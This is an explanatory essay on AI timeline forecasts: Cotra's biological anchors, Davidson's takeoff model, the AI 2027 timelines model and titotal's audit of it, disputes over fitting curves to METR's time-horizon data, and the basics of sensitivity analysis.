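For each year, the model compares the computation someone could afford with the range of requirements under each anchor. Suppose that in some year the affordable computation covers 90% of the short-horizon range and 40% of the medium-horizon range. The short-horizon anchor, with its 20% weight, then adds 18 percentage points to the probability that transformative AI is affordable by that year, and the medium-horizon anchor, with its 30% weight, adds 12. Adding up the contributions from all the anchors for each year produces the distribution of dates. The resulting probability was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100,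 with a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

When growth is steady, a reader can get a rough date without the full model, using the electric-car formula with computation in place of odds. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the wait in years is

*t = log(required / current) / log(g)*

GPT-3's 10^23 operations are twelve powers of ten short of 10^35, which is a little above the medium-horizon median. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or 0.556 powers of ten, closing the gap takes 12 / 0.556, or about 21.6 years. Counting from 2020, that gives a date around 2042. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, or 1.029 powers of ten, closing the gap takes 12 / 1.029, or about 11.7 years, which moves the date to around 2032.

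According to Alexander, Cotra expected growth of 3.6, and later measurements found 10.7. Her median was later than 2042 partly because she expected a burst of spending before 2025 and slower growth afterwards, and because spending in her model levels off as it approaches its limit.

Under the same rule, getting the requirement wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by 1.8 years if growth is 3.6-fold a year. The short- and long-horizon medians are seven powers of ten apart, which is almost 13 years at this rate, so Alexander goes too far in concluding that the choice of horizon hardly matters against a gap of twelve powers of ten. The anchors did little to distort the forecast because the high and low ones roughly cancelled out, and Alexander isn't sure whether this was good design or luck.

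It also isn't clear that events have ruled out the short horizon, as he suggests they have. He cites measurements by the evaluation group METR showing that AI systems can now complete tasks that take people much longer than seconds. But METR measures the length of the tasks a system can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon concerns the feedback a system needs in training. She gave the short-horizon anchor 20% partly because skills learned over short horizons might transfer to longer ones. A system that learned mainly by predicting the next word and can now do a day's programming would fit that anchor fairly well.

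### Davidson's extension and Crox's comparison

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy kept Cotra's framework and added a feedback loop. Davidson estimated that an AI system able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as one able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, closing that gap would take about seven years. In Davidson's model it takes about three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, which implies that effective compute grows more than twentyfold a year. Growth is faster in the model because AI systems that can already do part of the work speed up the research behind their successors. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson notes that counting this labour makes the forecast dates earlier. The median moved about ten years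 earlier, to 2043.

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's model with data from Epoch AI. Alexander applies the comparison to Cotra's model as well. Davidson and Cotra were both close on spending and the price of computation, though they ignored companies' tendency to run each training job for longer. They badly underestimated algorithmic progress, assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. The measured figure was 200%, which means that efficiency tripled each year.

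The simplified rule can separate the two errors. A forecast of 3.6-fold total growth a year, with 1.3-fold from algorithmic progress, implies that physical computation would grow about 2.8-fold a year. It actually grew 3.6-fold, which matches the forecast total only by coincidence.

| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close a gap of twelve powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6× | 21.6 |
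| With measured growth in physical computation | 4.7× | 17.9 |
| With measured algorithmic progress | 8.3× | 13.1 |
| With both | 10.7× | 11.7 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes more than eight of the roughly ten years of error.

Crox also reran Davidson's model and got a date of about 2030, compared with an original date that Crox gives as about 2040. The corrected growth rates account for only part of this change, though Alexander attributes it to them. Crox found that the measured rates by themselves moved the date to late 2034. The rest of the change came from lowering the requirement for full automation from 10^36 operations to about 2 × 10^32. Crox based the lower figure on a judgment that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. This new estimate is hard to check, and Crox acknowledges that it is the more debatable of the two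 changes.

### What Cotra had said about her weakest input

Cotra told readers, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and added that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model.

Cotra also explained her number, which she based mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They had retrained six image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match the performance of the first. The requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because researchers could aim directly at a clear benchmark in image recognition but couldn't yet measure progress on a system that didn't exist. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years, and said that many readers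 would want to change this estimate.

Cotra's adjustment explains less than half of the error, and most of it came from relying on image recognition. With the unadjusted 68%, the gap in the example would take about 18 years to close instead of 21.6. With the measured 200%, it takes about 13. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and is slower on easy ones where researchers have already found most of the improvements. The faster figure for language models has held up since. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* describes models as becoming three times cheaper to develop each year.

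Other people used Cotra's disclosure well before the measurements came in. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) cites the little time she had spent on the growth inputs as a reason to expect disagreement about them. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her figures, input by input, with those of forecasters in a 2022 tournament. The median forecaster expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, halving the computation required every 1.6 years. Yet the model gave only about a 20% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2050 with the forecasters' inputs, against 46% with hers, so they must have been considerably more pessimistic about prices or spending. The forecasters were closer than Cotra on algorithms but further off overall, so publishing the inputs didn't lead everyone to a better date.

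### Three objections and what happened

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He doubted that the amount of computation an AI system needs can be estimated from the amount used by a brain or by evolution, and he expected researchers to find new paradigms that no smooth trend in algorithmic progress could capture. An engineer in 1900 could not have built an aeroplane by spending more on the methods of the day. He also worried that readers would trust the numbers more than they should because the report was long and careful.

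Alexander finds that no such paradigm shift had happened by 2026 and that progress had stayed fairly smooth and measurable. The closest was around 2024, when developers began getting better results by having systems do more computation while answering a question. Cotra's model had no input for this. Alexander considers the effect too small to explain the error in her date. However, a method that gets more out of a system after training would count in her framework as a lower training requirement, which may partly explain why Crox lowered that requirement.

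Yudkowsky argued that the date would be earlier than Cotra's whether or not existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, because if they were, people would find new ones before then. His conclusion held up better than this reason for it, since existing methods turned out to be faster than Cotra expected and the date moved earlier without a new paradigm.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, answered that most of the critique concerned assumptions the report explicitly does not make about how transformative AI will be developed. He thought that people who expected it soon for unrelated reasons didn't need to change their minds because of the report. This is a fair defence of the calculation, which estimates only when one expensive route becomes affordable, but it is less convincing as a defence of the date. Cotra (2022), in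 *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalled that the model's results, about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050, had been close to her overall view at the time. She was using them as a forecast of transformative AI by any route.

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different objection, that the model was an elaborate way of stating a single assumption. If Moore's law continues and computation keeps getting cheaper, there will eventually be enough for anything, even simulating evolution. Alexander replies that the model also depends on no meteor hitting the Earth, but is still useful for calculating a date. The comparison understates the objection, because the price of computation helps determine the date. It matters more for later dates. Spending that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years reaches 1% of American GDP in the early 2040s. After that, nearly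 all further growth has to come from cheaper computation and better algorithms. Moore's law therefore matters a great deal to a median forecast in the 2050s and very little to one around 2030.

Nostalgebraist chose the wrong input but was right that the result depended on one or two. He had also briefly mentioned algorithmic progress, quoting Cotra's admission and noting that her estimate was based on a single paper about image recognition. Alexander thinks a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified and measured the same weakness.

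Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it held key growth rates at single values. Cotra gave the requirement a distribution spanning many powers of ten, but computation became affordable along one fixed path. An early date was therefore possible only if the requirement turned out to be very low, which is why the forecast chance of transformative AI by 2030 was only about 8%. In the simplified example, someone certain of 3.6-fold growth has to rule out closing a gap of twelve powers of ten in twelve years, while someone who gives 10.7-fold growth a 20% chance has to give closing it by then a 20% chance too.

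Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, also expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had, and his version of the model had a median of 2036. He was right on both counts, but using distributions alone might not have corrected the forecast. A cautious modeller using the evidence available in 2020 could have estimated algorithmic progress at 20% to 70% a year and still missed 200%. Cotra did publish alternative settings, and the earliest median she considered plausible was 2040.

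### Did the date come first?

A commenter on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten article suggested that social pressure might have more or less settled the date in advance. If Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, she might have adjusted something else until the model again produced a date that sounded reasonable. The commenter saw this as the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, not as dishonesty, and suspected the same of Carlsmith's 5%. Both had later revised their estimates in the direction that opinion around them was moving. Cotra had said that her revision came mostly from further thought and discussion, not from events, so there was no obvious reason for it to go that way.

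Alexander answered that the details had made him less suspicious. He said that only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra was writing, so she had little choice of figure, and that her other inputs were roughly correct. The commenter replied that Cotra's 2022 update, which moved her median to about 2040, listed about five reasons for an earlier date, none of them simply faster algorithmic progress. A reasonable person could therefore have reached an earlier date in 2020 by changing other parts of the model. This shows that Cotra could have adjusted the result, but not that she did, and the commenter conceded that the suspicion is hard to disprove.

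Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had done what the commenter describes, though in the opposite direction from the one social pressure would suggest. He recalls that when Cotra's spreadsheet came out, he changed each input to what he thought was right and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked him why, if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050 equally well, he didn't admit that the intuition came first and the inputs afterwards. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his own intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. His date has held up much better than Cotra's, but that doesn't show which of them was more influenced by a date they already had in mind.

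## Assumptions hidden inside a published model

Cotra told readers which of her inputs she had researched least, so anyone who doubted it knew what to change. But modellers can publish all their inputs and code without anyone, including themselves, noticing which assumption matters most. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project released the story *AI 2027* with several supporting technical documents. One of them, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), forecast when AI would take over the programming in AI research. It set out its inputs in tables and linked to the code. Two months later, the blogger titotal, a computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI, published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, which found that much of the result came from a rule that the write-up stated in a single sentence.

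### What the model forecast

The forecast concerns the arrival of a *superhuman coder* inside the leading AI company. This is an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The exact definition requires that the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many copies as it has research engineers, with each copy finishing tasks thirty times as fast as the best engineer. The tasks include programming an experiment but not deciding which experiment is worth running.

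One of the model's two methods extends a trend in *time horizons*. A time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR reported in March 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months since 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model it had tested, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic each estimated how long a superhuman coder's horizon would have to be, and how quickly horizons would grow to that length.

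| Input | Central value | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 15 minutes | none |
| Horizon required (Lifland) | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Horizon required (Jurkovic) | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Time for the first doubling | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Chance that doublings keep getting faster | 45% (Lifland), 40% (Jurkovic) | none |
| How much faster, if they do | each takes 10% less time than the last | none |
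| Extra time to make the system fast and cheap | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Speed of algorithmic research with superhuman coders (Lifland) | 8.5 times normal | 2.5 to 40 times |

The long horizons are measured in working time, at 2,000 hours per year. Both forecasters also assigned a 10% probability to doublings slowing down and the remaining probability to a constant doubling time.

To turn these ranges into a forecast, they ran a simulation thousands of times. Each run draws a value for every uncertain input, perhaps 3.8 months for the first doubling and two years for the required horizon, and calculates one arrival date. The forecast probability of a superhuman coder by a given year is the share of runs in which it has arrived by then. This avoids the weakness Hobbhahn had found in Cotra's model, where growth followed one fixed path.

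At Lifland's central values, the horizon must grow from 15 minutes to ten working years, a factor of 80,000, which takes about 16.3 doublings. At 4.5 months each, the doublings take 73 months, and making the system fast and cheap adds four more. This total of 77 months assumes progress at the 2024 pace, but the model has AI systems speeding up research along the way, which shortens the wait to about 40 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the 73 months become 37, and the total wait, including the research speedup, is about 21 months. The model then subtracts a little time because companies have better systems than they have released. The run with constant doubling times ends in mid-2028, and the run with shrinking ones ends in late 2026. Lifland's median over all the runs is August 2027, between those two dates.

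Lifland put more weight on the other method, called benchmarks-and-gaps. It starts from the date when AI systems match the best human performance on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. It then adds the time for horizons to grow until systems can handle difficult coding projects lasting weeks, and the time to close six further gaps, such as coping with very large codebases and working without automatic tests. Lifland's central guesses were about 18 months for the growth in horizons and 24.5 months for the six gaps together. His median by this method was December 2028, while professional forecasters from FutureSearch, using their own inputs, got 2032.

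Lifland's "all-things-considered" median was 2030, a date that neither method produced. He reached it by adjusting for influences outside the models, such as geopolitics and the wider economy. As titotal points out, the write-up gives no further information about this adjustment, so a reader who disagrees with 2030 can recalculate the models' contribution but not the adjustment.

### An infinite horizon in 45 months

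Lifland and Jurkovic described the faster-growing curve in words and printed no equation for it. The equation takes one line to derive. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, then *n* doublings take

*4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months*

The total stays below 45 months however large *n* becomes, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. The horizon becomes infinite 45 months after the start, around the beginning of 2029, even without any speed-up from AI research assistants. After that, the formula gives no sensible value. titotal calculated the horizon for 2030 and got a complex number with a negative real part.

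The 45 months is the first doubling time divided by the 10% reduction, so it doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the required one. If the best AI system of 2025 could manage only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, reaching a ten-year horizon would take about 52 doublings instead of 16, but the calculation would still give 45 months.

| Time taken by each doubling | From 15 minutes to 10 years | From 15 nanoseconds to 10 years |
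|---|---|---|
| Always 4.5 months | 73 months | 234 months |
| 5% less than the last | 51 months | 84 months |
| 10% less than the last | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% less than the last | 28 months | 30 months |

Making the system sixty billion times worse delays the superhuman coder by more than thirteen years if the doubling time is constant, but by only about eight months under the published 10% rule. The rule also makes the forecasters' own disagreement look smaller than it is. Jurkovic's required horizon is one eightieth of Lifland's, which puts their dates 28 months apart with a constant doubling time but only about eight months apart under the 10% rule.

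A Reddit user called mambo-12345 set the measured horizon to 15 nanoseconds in the actual simulation. According to titotal, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035 because more than half of the runs used constant or slowing doublings. The measured horizon therefore had a large effect on the median but hardly any on the peak, which was the figure that supported the choice of 2027 for the story.

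Readers can apply the same test to any model they can run by replacing the data with absurd values and recalculating the forecast. If the conclusion barely changes, it depends on some assumption other than the data. The electric-car forecast passes this test. Lowering the starting share from 20% to twenty cars in a billion delays the date when electric cars reach half of sales from 2035 to around 2152. A model that fails the test may still be right, because some processes end in the same place from any starting point, as a cup of tea ends up at room temperature however hot it was. But the modeller then needs evidence for the process, and Lifland and Jurkovic gave no source for the 10% figure.

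The AI Futures Project answered this point in a reply to titotal in late 2025. The group thinks doublings get easier because the systems become more capable, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. On that basis, extending the 10% rule backwards implies that a system with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This is a good defence of the curve as an idea, because a curve anchored this way does respond to the starting horizon. But the reply doesn't supply evidence for the 10%, and the published code treated the starting horizon and the length of the first doubling as independent inputs, so nothing told a user who changed one that the other should change too.

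### What else the audit found

The starting horizon had no range, although METR's measurements are imprecise. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) put the error bars at roughly a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. A factor of two is one doubling, or 4.5 months, so this omission arguably made little difference. The missing range on the 10% looks more serious, because raising it from 5% to 15% cuts the wait from 51 months to 28. Yet when Lifland gave the 10% a range in a May 2025 update, his median moved by only one month. A median can stay nearly the same when an important input varies, because values that shorten the wait largely offset those that lengthen it.

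titotal also ran the model backwards. A *backcast* like this checks whether a model reproduces what has already happened, and this one did badly. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022 because of help from AI systems, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that such help made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. For earlier years the multiplier fell below one, as if AI assistants had been slowing researchers down. Because the speed-up applied to every run, the runs that the write-up called exponential also grew faster than exponentially. The faster-growing curve, which the speed-up steepened further, missed METR's past measurements by a wide margin.

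The best-known graph of the *AI 2027* forecast, a curve rising through METR's data points, did not come from the model. *AI 2027* showed it beside the explanation for expecting a superhuman coder in early 2027. In the caption, each doubling took 15% less time than the last, while the model used 10%. The graph also left out the two earliest systems, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the curve was only "meant to give a rough sense" of the model. By then Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the story's authors, had shared versions with newer measurements added, as weak evidence for the forecast.

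Critics made the same mistake in the opposite direction. After METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025, a LessWrong commenter, tdko, noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the graph showed four hours by the end of the year, and took this as strong evidence against the model. But four months of growth from 15 minutes, at the model's central doubling time of 4.5 months, gives about 28 minutes, so GPT-5's result was close to what the model implied, even though it was far below the graph.

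The benchmarks-and-gaps method includes a curve fit that turned out to have no direct effect on the result. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores to estimate when systems would reach 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. Because the scores couldn't show where the curve would level off, they assumed a ceiling of about 2.0. They reported that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved the date by only half a year or so, but every ceiling in that range is above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, systems would never reach 1.5. When titotal had a computer fit the ceiling too, the resulting curve had already almost stopped rising.

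The fitted curve put the date between early 2026 and early 2027, but the simulation took its dates from ranges that the forecasters had typed in, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. titotal first called this a falsehood, then apologised on learning that a table in the write-up listed those ranges. A careful reader could have found them, but the numbers still looked as if they came from the fitted curve rather than from the forecasters' judgement.

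titotal's broadest objection concerns the choice of curve. METR's data then consisted of eleven points. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers and each growing faster than exponentially, and the fits were almost indistinguishable. One was the AI 2027 curve without the research speed-up, and it reached infinity before 2030. The other, in which growth speeds up more gently, reached a horizon of a few months by then. titotal went on to draw six curves that someone could defend if allowed a plausible reason for ignoring some of the points. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from the middle of 2026 to 2035, or never.

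### The authors' reply

The AI Futures Project had offered to pay anyone who found errors, and it gave $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. It accepted that the graph should have come from the model or been labelled as not doing so, and it corrected the write-up in several places. The project had meanwhile found another mistake in the graph, in which each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon, instead of each doubling of the horizon, got 15% easier. It argued that the graph had understated the project's case, because the graph showed higher horizons for 2025 than the model did and so made new measurements look less favourable. It said the RE-Bench stage was a product of time pressure and dropped it from the successor model it published that December.

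The poor backcast led to the discovery of a coding error. As Lifland and Jurkovic explain in a correction, AI assistance in early 2025 made algorithmic research about 1.1 times as fast, and superhuman coders would make it 8.5 times as fast. They had meant to interpolate the extra speed, from 0.1 to 7.5, on a log scale, which makes research 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point. The code instead interpolated the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5, which makes it 3.06 times as fast at that point. In the run at Lifland's central values, correcting the error lengthened the wait from about 40 months to about 50. Over the whole simulation, the correction moved his median by nine months.

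The correction also improved the backcast of the faster-growing curve. The authors admit that this was partly luck, since they had not run a backcast before publishing, and say they would have noticed the error if they had. The sum and the code were public from the start, but the mistake was not exposed until someone ran the model in an unintended direction.

Lifland had already revised the model in May, following suggestions from Johnson. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, shifted the forecast by 13 months. All the corrections together moved the median of the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The authors describe revisions of this size as normal in a young field, and the new median was well inside the original 80% range, which ran to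 2039. But the difference between 55% and 30% is large for anyone using the forecast to decide what to do before 2028.

They conceded less about the curve itself. They agreed that their reasoning had been underdeveloped, and they withdrew one of their original arguments, that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal had pointed out that this makes growth look faster than it is, because the older models existed long before their release dates. But the authors said they should have given faster-than-exponential growth *more* than 45%, for two reasons.

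The first reason follows from how METR defines a horizon. An AI system that is better than people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, because there is no length at which it starts to fail. If researchers can build such a system with a finite amount of effective compute, horizons must at some stage grow faster than exponentially. titotal found infinite horizons absurd, since no one could do a task that takes a person forever. The authors think this confuses the difficulty of a task with a comparison against people. They imagine a human coder running a hundred times faster than normal, who could make a hundred attempts in the time allowed for one. Even a 2% chance of success per attempt would then give an 87% chance of at least one success, provided the coder can recognise it.

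The other reason concerns the skills each doubling requires. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks depends mostly on specialised knowledge, while going from thousand-year to two-thousand-year tasks depends on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. The authors expect those abilities to carry over from one long task to another, so that later doublings need less progress. titotal doubts that this applies to current systems, which learn from enormous numbers of examples and have far fewer examples of year-long projects.

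Both arguments support faster growth eventually, but neither gives much evidence about when it begins. To test his intuitions, Lifland estimated how hard successive doublings would be before checking what his estimates implied for the curve. They implied that it speeds up too early. He expects the effect to become substantial only when horizons reach weeks or months, and kept the same formula mainly because he found no better one that was equally simple. This delay matters in a forecast that starts at 15 minutes, because about seven of the sixteen doublings come before the horizon reaches a working week.

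titotal and the authors also disagreed on a more basic question, whether anyone should use such a model. titotal thought people were making life decisions based on it, and advised them to look for plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The authors answered that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, which is expensive now and pays off over decades, is betting on how soon AI will transform legal work, even if they won't put a number on it. Since the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone, the authors prefer to combine the two, and say they never asked readers to trust the model completely.

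They are right that refusing to model doesn't remove the assumption, but their argument is a weaker answer to titotal's complaint that the graphs and simulations made guesses look like findings. Readers will treat a date as intuition if they know it is, but when they see a fitted curve they may not realise that the date came from elsewhere. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

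### The choice of curve in 2026

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR extrapolates an exponential rather than an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, because horizon growth has shown no sign of slowing and the early part of a sigmoid looks just like an exponential. Small changes in early data can therefore greatly change the ceiling of a fitted sigmoid, as titotal found with RE-Bench.

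*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a sigmoid to the 50% horizons of 15 record-setting models, the newest from November 2025. Growth on a sigmoid slows after its *inflection point*, which the paper puts at 6 June 2025, eight months before it was published in February 2026. The sigmoid's average squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

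The comparison is weaker evidence against the exponential than it appears. The sigmoid has an extra adjustable number, and Ge and colleagues scored both curves on the same data they had used to fit them. They also measured errors in the horizon itself, so missing a two-hour horizon by ten minutes counts as much as missing a one-minute horizon by ten minutes. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so errors count in proportion to its length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. *Position*, a later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, calls for stricter evaluation of AI forecasts.

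They also suggested why progress might level off. In their account, basic language models had already begun to plateau by late 2024, and progress continued because developers trained models to reason step by step before answering. The gains from this training would slow from about June 2026, and overall progress would flatten without another breakthrough of similar size. This explanation gives readers more to evaluate than the fitted sigmoid does, because they can argue about whether another breakthrough is likely.

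The simple sigmoid failed almost at once. A sigmoid reaches half its final height at the inflection point. According to tdko, OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, and GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. A sigmoid with its inflection point between those values in June therefore levels off at around four hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, both of which METR added to its results in February 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, reached at least 16 hours. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 is half of METR's estimate, it is well above the four-hour ceiling.

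Alexander made fun of the paper in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential eventually bends but sees no reason to expect it to bend just when someone analyses it. For people who don't trust any model of AI progress, he proposes assuming that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If the trend began in 2019, that means about seven more years, with a 22% chance of it ending within two. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he had a stake in the dispute, but his rule is explicit enough for a critic to redo the calculation with another starting year.

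Comparing curves by how well they predict data they weren't fitted to is fairer, because an extra adjustable number no longer guarantees an advantage. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) did this with eight curves and four measures of ability, including METR's horizons. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, added another data point and repeated the process. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best description overall was two separate straight lines (on a logarithmic scale, in the case of horizons), one for models trained to reason and one for the rest, with the first two to three times as steep as the second.

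This counts against the ideas that a single steady exponential has held since 2023 and that progress had already slowed by early 2026. It doesn't test the plateau directly, because none of Epoch AI's eight curves levels off. It also doesn't confirm the AI 2027 curve, because several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts allowed, showed no acceleration.

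*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis from the same year, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Four shapes fitted METR's newer data about equally well. Steady exponential growth led to a 50% horizon of 125 years in mid-2032 on average, and a gently accelerating curve reached the same horizon at the end of 2029, while a curve with a ceiling almost never reached it. The analysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, as the AI 2027 curve does, but the estimate of that date hardly moved from the analyst's starting assumption. The measurements barely constrain when such a curve becomes infinite, a weakness that Mambo-12345's absurd input had also pointed to.

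Later work supports the pace of growth that Lifland and Jurkovic assumed more strongly than it supports any particular shape for the growth curve. The reanalysis puts the doubling time at 4.3 months if growth is exponential, close to their 4.5. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including tasks that no one in METR's trials had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

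A constant doubling time is only meaningful if doublings at different task lengths are comparable, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that they aren't. Between about two minutes and half an hour, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI systems. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend could appear to speed up while models pass through that range and slow down afterwards, even if the underlying rate of progress didn't change. The finding also goes against the 10% rule at short lengths, because doublings get harder just past half an hour.

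By 2026 the best models were completing most of METR's tasks, which made the newest points on the graph the least certain. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent horizons by up to 20% but changed older ones less, which alters the apparent bend in the curve. METR warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports new measurements of abilities that matter for AI research, which its title also describes as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially when longer tasks were included.

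Five of titotal's six curves lead to a superhuman coder, and all six rest on the assumption that a model's horizon on METR's tasks is a good guide to how well it can do a programmer's job. METR's November tests give some reason to doubt that assumption. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A superhuman coder, as Lifland and Jurkovic define it, only has to carry out experiments that someone else has chosen, so weak judgement may delay it less than it delays the fully automated research that follows in the story.

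## Finding the variables that drive the conclusion

titotal found the weak point in the *AI 2027* model by reading the equations and trying alternatives to whatever looked suspicious. This takes skill and some luck, and a model with fifty inputs offers too many suspects. Sensitivity analysis makes the search systematic. The analyst chooses the result that matters, gives each doubtful input a plausible range, runs the model many times with values from those ranges, and works out how much of the spread in the results comes from each input.

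*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes sensitivity analysis from uncertainty analysis. Uncertainty analysis measures the spread in a model's results, and sensitivity analysis attributes that spread to particular inputs. The *AI 2027* simulation was an uncertainty analysis. It showed how wide the range of dates was, but readers still had to work out which inputs made it wide.

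### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is to change one input, hold the others at their central values and see how far the result moves. Most of the table of electric-car dates in the first section uses this method. Lowering the starting share from 20% to 15% delayed the date by about 2.5 years, and lowering the yearly growth factor from 1.15 to 1.10 delayed it by about 4.6 years. Making both changes delays it by 8.3 years, more than the 7.1-year sum of the separate delays, because the share has further to rise and slower growth makes the whole rise take longer.

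The extra 1.2 years is an *interaction*, an effect that depends on the values of two or more inputs together. Here it is small, but an interaction can be the whole effect. Suppose a city will have driverless taxis only if the technology works and the council permits them, and a forecaster's baseline includes neither condition. Changing either condition alone produces no taxis, so someone testing one input at a time would conclude that neither matters.

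Changing one input at a time skips more combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli and colleagues illustrate this with a cube whose sides are the ranges of three inputs. Starting from the centre, the method can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so every point tested lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube, but with ten inputs the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space. The untested space matters because few forecasting models are linear. In a linear model, each input always has the same effect whatever the values of the others, so the analyst can calculate the results at the corners from those at the faces.

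### Dividing up the variance

To catch interactions, the analyst has to move all the inputs at once and then separate their effects. The usual way is to divide up the *variance* of the result, a measure of spread equal to the average squared distance from the mean. The *first-order index* of an input, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol introduced, is

*S_i = Var(E[y | x_i]) / Var(y)*

Here *E[y | x_i]* is the average result when input *x_i* has a particular value and the others vary. If this average moves a lot as *x_i* changes, the input has a large effect of its own. If the inputs are independent, the index is also the share of the variance that learning the true value of *x_i* would remove, on average.

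The *total index* adds every interaction in which the input takes part. *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025), a paper on biochemical models, credits it to Homma and Saltelli. Its formula is

*S_Ti = 1 − Var(E[y | all inputs except x_i]) / Var(y)*

The subtracted term is the share of the variance that the other inputs can explain without *x_i*, so whatever remains must involve *x_i*.

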